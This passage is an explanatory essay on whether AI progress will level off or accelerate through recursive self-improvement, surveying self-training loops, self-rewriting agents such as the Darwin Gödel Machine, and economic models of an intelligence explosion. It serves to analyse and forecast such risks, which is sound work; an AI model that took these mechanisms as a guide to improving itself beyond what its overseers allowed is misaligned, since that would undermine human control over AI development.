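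WeirdML used the same set of tasks throughout and showed no acceleration, as expected if Lewis's explanation is right. Epoch AI suggests another reason, which is that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on conditions like WeirdML's, where models get only five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a small break in the trend would be hard to detect. Neither explanation accounts for all of the later growth, since Fithian's easy range ends at 30 minutes.

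Progress may have sped up again since then. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a November 2026 post, summarises a METR investigation of Anthropic that had access to unreleased models. The investigation found that capabilities had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to research. According to the post, one could still argue from public models alone that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in pace before or after it. Either pattern could come from a series of S-curves or from growth that simply accelerates.

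### Judging a trend by its age

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander thinks the best way to forecast a trend is to understand the process behind it, as an engineer could for a jet engine. For people who don't trust any model of AI progress, he suggests defaulting to Lindy's law, under which a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. This doesn't require choosing a curve.

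He gives the example of a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago. It is very unlikely to erupt in the next hour, because a visitor would have to arrive at the very end of a long wait. A geyser that erupted ten minutes ago is quite likely to erupt again within the hour.

To put numbers on this, suppose an observer comes across a trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A trend that has lasted a years will last more than T years in total only if that fraction is less than a/T, so

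P(total life > T) = a/T

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it lasts more than nine years in total is 7/9, so the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The chance of lasting more than 14 years is one half, which gives a median of seven more years. (The mean is infinite under this formula, so "about as long again" has to refer to the median.)

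The answer depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander says most people choose 2019 as the start somewhat arbitrarily, and that AI had been improving dramatically since at least 2017. Under his rule, the starting point is the last time the trend changed. Epoch AI's results suggest this was September 2024, when reasoning models arrived.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
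|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| September 2024 | 1.7 years | 54% |

A trend can also end by speeding up, as happened in 2024, and capability would then reach a dangerous level sooner. The 22% covers both speed-ups and slowdowns, so if one accepts the seven-year age, it is too high an estimate of the chance that progress flattens within two years.

The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People start arguing about whether a trend will last once it has become impressive or expensive, which may be more likely near its end. If so, the trend's age alone isn't enough to estimate how much longer it will last.

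The rule also doesn't account for what would have to happen for the trend to continue. If time horizons doubled every seven months for another seven years, they would go from a working week to about 80 years of work, and METR could not time anyone on such tasks. Developers would have to keep increasing their investment or find much more efficient methods. Alexander writes that forecasters who model these inputs expect that computing power can keep growing at its current rate for another few years, but are less sure whether self-improving AI systems could then speed up progress.

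## What happens when an AI system is set to improve itself

Several research groups have already set AI systems to improve themselves on a small scale. In some experiments a language model trains on its own best answers, and in others a program rewrites its own code. Where researchers published results for each round of training, most of the gain came in the early rounds.

### AlphaGo Zero

*LongZero* (2026), a paper on training language models, traces learning without human data back to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017. Its neural network started with only the rules and at first played at random. In each position, the network suggested moves and a search program explored how the game might continue, usually finding a better move than the network's first choice. The system played against itself this way, and DeepMind trained the network to predict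 the search's choices and the winner. This training improved the network, which made later searches stronger.

After about 36 hours, the program overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind then trained a deeper network for 40 days. It took about 21 days to match AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, which was roughly 1,100 points above the Lee Sedol version on the Elo rating scale. In the remaining 19 days, it gained only about 330 more points. Elo ratings have no maximum, so a ceiling on the score doesn't explain this slowdown.

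Go suits self-improvement unusually well. The rules determine who won, so every game is scored correctly, and in self-play the opponent improves at the same pace as the player, so the games never become too easy. Even with these two advantages, progress in Go slowed, and language models usually have to improve without either.

### Training a model on its own answers

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies the basic self-improvement loop for language models. The model writes many answers to each question and grades them, for example by reasoning about each one and marking it right or wrong. The researchers then train the model on the answers that pass and repeat the process with the new model.

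The loop can work only if the model judges answers better than it produces them. Song and colleagues measure this with the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers that pass − accuracy of all answers

If training reproduces the selected answers faithfully, one round should raise accuracy by about the size of this gap. The table gives the gap for four sizes of the open model family Qwen-1.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

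| Parameters | Accuracy before the loop | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 4.1 points |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.8 points |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 3.1 points |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 3.6 points |

When the researchers repeated the loop, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly for the largest model as for the smallest. Moving up one model size added 4 to 11 points, more than the initial gap in every case.

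Accuracy alone would have overstated how well the loop worked. In the first round, the two smaller models improved by more than the gap because training also taught them to put answers in the format the test required. That extra gain came from following instructions and could happen only once.

On trivia questions, the gap was close to zero at every model size. A model that never learned a fact has little basis for recognising the right answer. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited, even though checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and the answers it selected were 17 points more accurate. A model can therefore be too weak at judging its own answers to start improving itself.

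### Why selection runs out

Suppose a checker is twice as likely to pass a right answer as a wrong one. Keeping only the answers that pass then doubles the odds that an answer is right. If that ratio stayed the same in every round, the odds would grow exponentially and accuracy would follow a logistic curve towards its ceiling of 100%. A model that began with 1% right answers would exceed 50% accuracy in the seventh round.

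In practice the checker is better on some questions than on others. Suppose the model starts with even odds of answering each question correctly, and the checker favours right answers two to one on 70% of questions and wrong answers two to one on the other 30%.

| Rounds completed | Right at first attempt | Right at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 56.7% | 99.5% |
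| 2 | 62.0% | 96.8% |
| 4 | 67.6% | 83.6% |
| 8 | 69.8% | 71.1% |

Accuracy levels off at 70% because the checker favours the right answer on only 70% of questions. On the other 30%, each round removes some of the right answers the model used to find. Selecting the answers the checker favours both limits accuracy and reduces the variety of the model's answers.

Song and colleagues saw this pattern in the 7-billion-parameter model. Over successive rounds, it solved more problems when it had only a few attempts, but fewer when it had many. The loss disappeared when they used the true answers to select the model's solutions. It persisted when the 72-billion-parameter model did the checking, because that model still passed some wrong answers. A better checker therefore raises the limit on improvement, but only a very accurate one preserves the variety of the model's answers. Even that may not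 be enough, since a checker can't select a right answer that the model never produces, and the reinforcement-learning runs of Cheng and colleagues slightly reduced the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts.

### A formula for the closing gap

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turned the same idea into equations. They let S be the model's uncertainty about an ordinary answer and V its uncertainty about the best of several answers, chosen partly by its own grades. Lower values are better, and the gap is G = S − V. They assume that

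dS/dt = −α(kG − b)

dV/dt = −β(kG − b)

where t is the number of passes through the training questions. The constants α and β set how fast solving and judging improve, while k and b describe how strongly the gap drives both. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b)

The gap therefore shrinks exponentially towards b/k. If G₀ is the gap at the start, the total fall in S is

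α/(α − β) × (G₀ − b/k)

This curve is steepest at the start, so it resembles only the upper half of an S-curve. Its ceiling depends heavily on how fast judging improves relative to solving. A model whose judging never improves (b = 0) gains exactly its initial gap. If judging improves half as fast as solving, the model gains twice the initial gap, and at 90% of the speed it gains ten times the initial gap. If both improved equally fast, the gap would never close and progress would continue at a constant rate.

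Sun and colleagues assume that solving improves faster than judging, so their equations can't prove that self-improvement has to level off. The evidence comes from their measurements, in which the gap between the two narrowed. Over ten passes, the predicted curves fitted the uncertainty of the small model Phi-4-mini with R² above 0.9, though many smoothly falling curves would fit about as well. Accuracy is a better measure of improvement, because uncertainty can also fall when a model becomes more confident in wrong answers.

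| Model and questions | Before | After self-training | With some answers from a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | 30.3% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 73.4% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 36.0% | 49.2% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 63.1% | 88.7% | 87.9% |

These gains are much larger than the gaps in Song and colleagues' experiments. However, accuracy was measured on the datasets' training questions, so the models may have improved less on unfamiliar ones.

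For the last column, the researchers replaced some of the model's selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. DeepSeek-V3 scores 91.2% on GSM8K, so its answers could add little there. On MATH, a harder set, it scores 60.5%, but the small models stayed well below that. The timing of the outside answers, whether early, late or spread evenly over training, made little difference.

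### Loops that write their own questions

A model eventually has little left to learn from a fixed set of questions. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a model that invents coding tasks to learn from and then solves them. Running the code provides a reliable check on its answers.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to do without one. They started with two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The loop works as follows:

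1. The Challenger trains to write questions on which the Solver is unsure. Its reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of the Solver's answers that agree with the most common one, so the reward is highest when half of them agree. A penalty discourages similar questions.
2. The trained Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times.
3. The most common answer becomes the label, meaning the answer that training treats as correct. The researchers keep questions on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree with the label.
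4. The Solver trains on these questions, and the next round begins with the improved Solver.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks. Google's Gemini judged whether the labels were right.

| Round | Average score | Change | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | | |
| 1 | 48.1 | +5.5 | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | +0.4 | 56% |
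| 3 | 49.1 | +0.7 | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | −2.6 | 42% |

The first round produced more than four fifths of the gain, and the fourth undid about 40% of it. The new questions got harder, as intended, but this made the Solver's most common answer, which was used to check its work, wrong more often.

Wrong labels can't fully explain the decline. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when 49% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated data also reduces variety and amplifies a model's biases. When one model did both jobs, its labels were less accurate from the start, and its score fell in every round after the first.

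A reliable checker didn't guarantee a better result either. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the same Qwen model scored 46.4 in mathematics after training with Absolute Zero and 49.9 after training with R-Zero, though R-Zero's score differs slightly between their tables. With another small model, OctoThinker-3B, Absolute Zero did better on general reasoning, scoring 16.0 to R-Zero's 11.1. Code can check only some kinds of task, and practice on those may help less with other kinds.

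It is also hard to judge a model's progress from the rewards it earns in a self-improvement loop. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) reports that the solver's reward for accuracy dropped sharply whenever a new batch of harder questions arrived. The model hadn't become worse, so researchers need a fixed outside test to tell whether it is improving.

Later versions change different parts of the loop. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) doesn't train a challenger, but still takes its labels from the solver's answers. *J-Zero* (2026) develops a judge alongside the challenger and the solver, which could help if the judge improves as quickly as they do. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the method to agents that use a search tool. It attributes the weakness of earlier loops on open-ended factual questions partly to a lack of varied data and tools. Search can supply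 facts that the model never learned and so can't get by selecting among its own answers.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

An AI agent consists of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model tools and instructions. The agent can improve itself by rewriting this code while the model stays the same. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the changes instead.

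The system keeps an archive of agents, starting with one that can only run commands and edit files. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The parent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code to create a new agent. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and joins the archive if it works and can still edit code. Weak agents can stay, because one of their features may be useful later.

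After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run, the best score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better editing tools and ways of handling long inputs. Zhang and colleagues found that versions without the archive, or with a fixed agent making all the changes, did worse. The comparison with the fixed agent is good evidence of some self-improvement, since agents that had improved at coding were also better at improving the code.

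The recursion was still narrow because the underlying models never changed and the system couldn't alter the rule for choosing parents. Better tools can help a model use more of its ability, but they probably can't make up for all the knowledge or reasoning it lacks. Many of the new features also worked with other models, so a stronger model could start with the tools an earlier one had built.

Successors have relaxed some of these limits. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by all of its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Editing that procedure may lead to better changes, but the system still needs a way to test which changes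 are better.

AlphaEvolve, a related system from Google DeepMind, improves programs for other purposes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model alters the more successful programs in a population and an evaluator scores the results. The user usually supplies the evaluator, which can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, so people still did much of the judging.

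### Does each new model bring a new ceiling?

A stronger base model changes both the starting point and the range of answers that a loop can select from. In a small comparison from the R-Zero experiments, the loop took the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 42.6 to 49.9. The 8-billion-parameter version went from 48.6 to 53.7, so it started roughly where the smaller one had finished, as in a series of successive S-curves. The match was probably a coincidence, because it didn't recur in the OctoThinker family, where the small model stopped at 29.3 and the larger one started at 36.4. In both families, the larger model ended higher.

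Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, compares successive generations on a task closer to AI research. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

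If the original code took 100 minutes, Opus 4's version would take about 33 and Mythos Preview's just under two. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that real training runs did not become 52 times faster. Comparing the two models is more informative than looking at either speed-up alone, because both had the same task.

Even so, the results don't show that each model has its own ceiling, because they give only the average final speed-up and not the progress made along the way. Opus 4 might have levelled off at a threefold speed-up, or it might have kept improving slowly with more attempts. The chips limit how fast the code can run, so the speed-ups must eventually level off for every model.

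Between the releases of Opus 4 and Mythos Preview, people improved Claude's training and used more compute. The loop itself didn't turn one model into the other, because the models in it were rewriting code for a small test model. Claude did contribute to Anthropic's wider work, and by May 2026 it was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. But that share doesn't measure how much Claude contributed to progress, because a few lines that change the training method may matter more than thousands that tidy up a tool.

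Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open research problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents also didn't fully solve the problem despite their near-maximum score, as their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

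Choosing what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic asked several Claude models to suggest the next step at 129 points where one of its researchers had gone off course. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 other points, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that the models' research judgement is improving with each generation, although the judge was also a Claude model.

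To find out how much of the improvement between generations comes from AI, a developer would have to train two versions of the next model with the same compute, one with the earlier model's help and one without. To see whether the ceiling had moved, the developer would also have to let each model work on the same task until it stopped making progress.

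## Whether AI research that feeds on itself would run through successive S-curves

Once AI systems do most of the research on their successors, every improvement also increases research capacity, because the same chips can run more AI researchers or better ones. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Whether progress speeds up or dies away depends on which effect is stronger.

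### When each doubling comes sooner

Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing can do, and let H be the total research effort so far. The returns to research, r, are the number of times A doubles for each doubling of H. If both start at 1,

A = H^r

To double A, H has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the workforce is also twice as large each time. Each doubling therefore takes

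2^(1/r)/2

times as long as the last. At r = 1 the two effects cancel out. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 17.8 years | No limit |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 3.3 years | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |
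| 1.9 | 0.72 | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

Economists usually split r into two parts. In the version that Toby Ord discusses in his Forethought article, research adds to efficiency at the rate

dA/dt = δL^λ·A^(1−β)

where L is the workforce and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When L grows in proportion to A, progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, and r is λ/β. Duplication makes the doublings change length more gradually, but the threshold is still r = 1.

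In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, reviewed the evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

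In the simple model, the pace of progress grows as A^(1−1/r), where A is the efficiency of software. For the pace to rise tenfold, software has to become about 130 times as efficient if r is 1.9, the top of that range, but a million times as efficient if r is 1.2, the bottom. At the lower estimate, progress would therefore accelerate dramatically only if software still had enormous room to improve.

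Chan and colleagues also warn that the estimates rely on limited data and simplified models. The data come from years when people did nearly all the research and computing power was growing quickly. An automated workforce with a fixed stock of chips would work under different conditions.

### What extra researchers can't replace

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the answer depends on how easily research labour can replace experimental compute. For example, suppose research output is 2/(1/L + 1/E), where L is labour, E is compute for experiments, and both start at 1. With E fixed, ten times as much labour raises output by 82%, and even unlimited labour only doubles it.

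When compute is scarce and labour cannot easily replace it, software progress can explode only if existing knowledge makes new discoveries so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could also have set off the explosion. No such explosion has happened. If labour can replace compute more easily, a large enough workforce can make up for the shortage, and the returns to research again affect whether progress explodes.

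Whitfill and Wu tried to measure which case applies, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues call the results inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). According to Chan and colleagues, much depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. If researchers can predict large runs from small ones, as they sometimes could in the learning-curve studies, compute is a weaker constraint.

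Work that only people can do is another possible bottleneck. If an AI system can't choose good experiments, for example, someone else still has to choose them, even if a million copies of the system are running. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives two conditions that must both hold: AI has to become cheaper to run fast enough to outpace diminishing returns, and it has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. If cheaper AI alone would give returns of 1.25, but the human tasks limit them to 0.75, the lower figure determines the outcome.

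### An explosion with a ceiling

Even if r starts well above 1, it has to fall eventually, because no program can be infinitely efficient. The next table shows a case in which r is 1.6 during the first doubling and falls by 0.1 with each later doubling. The first doubling again takes four months.

| Doubling | r | Time it takes | Time since the start | Efficiency reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.6 | 4.0 months | 4 months | 2 |
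| 4th | 1.3 | 2.2 months | 1 year | 16 |
| 7th | 1.0 | 1.9 months | 1.5 years | 128 |
| 10th | 0.7 | 3.2 months | 2.1 years | 1,024 |
| 12th | 0.5 | 10 months | 3.4 years | 4,096 |
| 14th | 0.3 | 12 years | 18 years | 16,384 |

This is an S-curve, although its first half is steeper than an exponential. The doublings are shortest when r passes 1, about a year and a half after the start. Efficiency gains most per month during the eleventh and twelfth doublings, so a plot on a linear scale would still show acceleration a year after the doublings had begun to lengthen.

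Estimates of the real ceiling differ so much that even someone who knew r exactly would have little idea how fast progress could get. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the economy, allows maximum software efficiency to be anywhere from 50 times to 100 million times its level at the start of 2025. If r stayed at 1.2 until software reached the ceiling, progress could become at most 1.9 times as fast under the lowest ceiling and 22 times as fast under the highest. If r stayed at 1.9, it could become at most 6 times as fast under the lowest and about 6,000 times as fast under the highest.

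The main argument for a high ceiling comes from the human brain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates very roughly that language models use 100,000 times (about 17 doublings) as much computation to learn as people use by adulthood, and describes the brain itself as far from the limit. The comparison shows that a much more efficient learner can exist, but not that engineers could build one by improving today's networks.

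In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden used interviews to estimate how far efficiency could rise above the brain's, then asked others to review the results. In a later discussion, one of the two researchers called these estimates "especially speculative" and accepted that the range should be much wider. A wider range makes both a very large explosion and an early plateau more likely.

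Ord lists several kinds of ceiling, which fit the distinction between successive and nested S-curves well. Even the best possible neural network might fall far short of what another kind of algorithm could do with the same chips, and the best silicon chip might fall far short of what physics allows. A new paradigm could lift either of those limits, but the whole series would still be capped by the limits of intelligence itself, such as the impossibility of predicting some chaotic systems far ahead, and by the energy available in the solar system. An explosion might also stop much earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

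Hardware could also raise the ceiling on what software achieves. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. If software levelled off, AI could still help to design and build more chips. Chip factories take years to build, so there might be a visible pause between the software and hardware curves.

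### How quickly the loop can turn

If improvement were continuous, infinitely many doublings would happen in about three years at r = 1.2. Ord points out that real improvement happens in steps, because an AI system has to design, train and test a successor before the successor can do any research. He calls the time this takes the generation time.

Growth could reach infinity by a certain date only if the generation time shrank towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. Ord's example is Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model of computers that speed up their own development, in which each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. If the generation time has any minimum, however short, growth can't reach infinity by any date, but it can still be faster than exponential if each generation improves by a larger factor than the last.

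A short minimum generation time makes little practical difference, however. Suppose a loop doubles efficiency with each generation, up to a ceiling of a million-fold, or 20 doublings. The first generation takes 16 weeks, and each one after that takes half as long as the last. Without a minimum, the loop reaches the ceiling just before week 32. With a minimum of one week, it gets there in week 46. With a minimum of 12 weeks, it takes nearly five years.

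Large training runs can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, so 12 weeks seems a reasonable minimum for a loop that trains each model from scratch. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model, but nobody knows how much they can gain this way. Quick loops often change only a small part of the system, as with the agents that rewrote their own code.

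Ord thinks a plausible explosion would have four phases, which together would form one large S-curve with an unusually steep middle. AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. Growth then speeds up as AI shortens the generation time. Once that time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, it levels off as a logistic curve.

He also warns against relying too heavily on measurements of current returns, because whether growth eventually explodes depends on how returns change over time. An r of 1.5 today is evidence for an explosion, but r could fall below 1 next year. A low r could also rise as AI takes over more of the work.

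### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so a doubling of software efficiency doesn't double the research workforce. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply three numbers:

- the returns to research, r
- the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- the number of ECI points that a given proportional rise in software efficiency adds

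If the product is greater than 1, progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. They estimate r at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year. The third number is about 6.5, meaning that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 ECI points. With these values, each ECI point has to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the product to exceed 1.

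To estimate the actual rise, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Claude models 16 points apart. When the earlier one came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

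That conclusion depends heavily on r, however. The table keeps their figure of 6.5 and uses other estimates of the returns to research.

| Estimate of r | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.0, used by Cunningham and colleagues | 15% |
| 1.2, low estimate in Chan and colleagues | 13% |
| 1.9, high estimate in Chan and colleagues | 8% |
| 2.1, if efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% |

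The last row uses a 2026 estimate of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues list but leave out of their calculation. It keeps their estimate that research inputs triple each year. With either of the two highest values of r, a 9% gain would be enough.

The average since early 2025 may also hide a recent change. If the first ten points made researchers only 1.4 times as productive and the last six brought the total to four times, productivity rose 19% per point over those six. But engineers who finish their coding four times as fast don't necessarily produce four times as much research, since they may still be waiting for experiments. With errors this large in both directions, we can't tell from the calculation which side of the threshold the loop is on. The calculation is more useful for identifying what AI companies would need to measure.

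Anthropic has published one such measurement. Chan and colleagues report that in March 2026 AI was completing 1% of the company's research and development with only broad human supervision, and that by August the share was 26%. If that 26% took no time and people did the rest at their old speed, research and development would go 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed this way would require a share of 50%, and a tenfold increase would require 90%. A steep rise in AI's share can therefore come with a modest increase in speed, though the true effect could be larger because AI also speeds up work that people still lead.

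METR's investigation of Anthropic, by contrast, pointed to progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Even if that is right, a single doubling is not yet a self-sustaining acceleration. That would require the pace to keep rising while staff and chips stayed the same, but both have changed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Some of the recent speed-up may therefore come from using much more AI labour, and that share can't grow 100-fold many times.

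### Finding the next paradigm

If a paradigm runs out, the loop continues only if people or AIs find another. The basic condition also applies at this larger scale. If each paradigm multiplies the effective research workforce by M before it levels off, and each new paradigm takes D times as much effort to find as the last, then each wait for a new paradigm is D/M times as long as the one before. With M = 1,000 and D = 100, each wait is a tenth as long as the last, so the S-curves come closer together. If D is 10,000 instead, each wait is ten times as long as the last, and the series soon stalls.

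This assumes that a thousand times as many researchers search a thousand times as fast. If they speed up the search only by the square root of their number, or about 32-fold, even D = 100 makes each wait three times as long. No one has measured D for AI. The field has had few paradigms, and people found all of them while research budgets and computing power were also changing.

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect growth to become S-shaped when it meets frictions, but say that nobody knows when that will happen. They think new paradigms are likely to arise when researchers hit the ceiling of the current one, but that such shifts are nearly impossible to predict. They also give a reason to think AI could keep up as research gets harder. Sustaining Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, but at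 recent growth rates, effective compute could support 18 times as many AI researchers in little more than a year. This comparison covers only the thinking, since experiments can take just as long with more researchers.

AI may also be better at improving a paradigm than at replacing it. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where checking an idea takes little time and compute, such as making existing models run faster. Testing a new model design can require a long training run. They describe the likely result as "growth spurts". If code uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, AI can at most double its efficiency before that source of progress runs out. If training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one, even cutting that stage's compute to zero would only double overall efficiency. Progress would pause until AI learned to improve the other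 stage.

The sources of past efficiency gains could show whether this matters. Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains largely to many small changes that add up, rather than to a few breakthroughs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), instead attribute most of the gain they can explain since 2012 to a single change, the move from older networks that read text one word at a time to transformers. The advantage of transformers grows with scale, so small experiments understate it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach's team put efficiency gains in the main stage of training at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Over ten years, those rates compound to gains of about 58-fold and 9,500-fold.

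If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a smooth trend in efficiency can hide a dependence on one invention. An estimate of r based on that trend would include the effect of the transformer, and would be too high for an AI workforce that could refine transformers but not find their successor. Gains that depend on scale would also weaken a software loop running on a fixed stock of chips. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms stop helping once they have advanced too far for the available training compute. They add that researchers may have found mostly large-scale improvements because developers were paying for large scale. With fixed compute, researchers might look for other kinds.

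Another worry is that AI systems learn mainly from ideas people have already had. Genewein and colleagues think a language model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity if it were trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. This is an intuition rather than an experimental result, and people also needed two more centuries of mathematics and measurement after Newton to get there. But if AI can't form new basic concepts, a million copies could quickly exhaust the current paradigm and then stall until people find the next one. Genewein and colleagues suggest that learning by interacting with the world, instead of from text, might overcome this barrier.

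### How long the wait might be

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that language models can't reach human-level AI, and asks how large a change it would take. A successor could differ from them as much as transformers differ from earlier deep learning, or as much as deep learning differs from what came before it. Transformers are nine years old and modern deep learning is 16, so he uses Lindy's law to put the median wait at nine years for an advance as large as transformers and 16 years for one as large as deep learning.

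The rule gives a 25% chance that the wait for the next advance is less than a third of the time since the last one. That is about three years for an advance the size of the transformer and five for one the size of deep learning, which is soon enough to matter to anyone planning for advanced AI. But the estimate depends on what counts as an advance of the same size, much as Modis's forecasts depend on what counts as a milestone. Alexander's list also includes step-by-step reasoning, from 2024, and for an advance of that size the rule gives a 25% chance within eight months.

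Alexander also argues that the next paradigm will probably start where language models stop. Companies have little reason to risk money on alternatives while scaling still works. If it stopped working, they would try the proposals they already had, and the most successful one would immediately have access to huge amounts of compute. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but in his view most of that time went into scaling up, which companies have now done.

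This is plausible if the new paradigm runs on the same chips and can use the same data. It is less plausible for some of the alternatives that Genewein and colleagues mention, such as analogue computing or chips that imitate neurons, which would need new factories. The incentives Alexander describes could also make the pause longer than the few months he expects, because if companies put little into alternatives until scaling fails, the proposals will be immature when they are needed.

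### Arguments from science and evolution

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that self-improving systems already exist and don't explode. His best example is science, which produces better instruments, computers and methods that scientists use to do more science. Yet he judged that progress in fields such as physics and medicine had been roughly linear while the resources going into them grew exponentially. He attributed this to problems getting harder, larger fields being harder to coordinate, and new researchers needing longer training.

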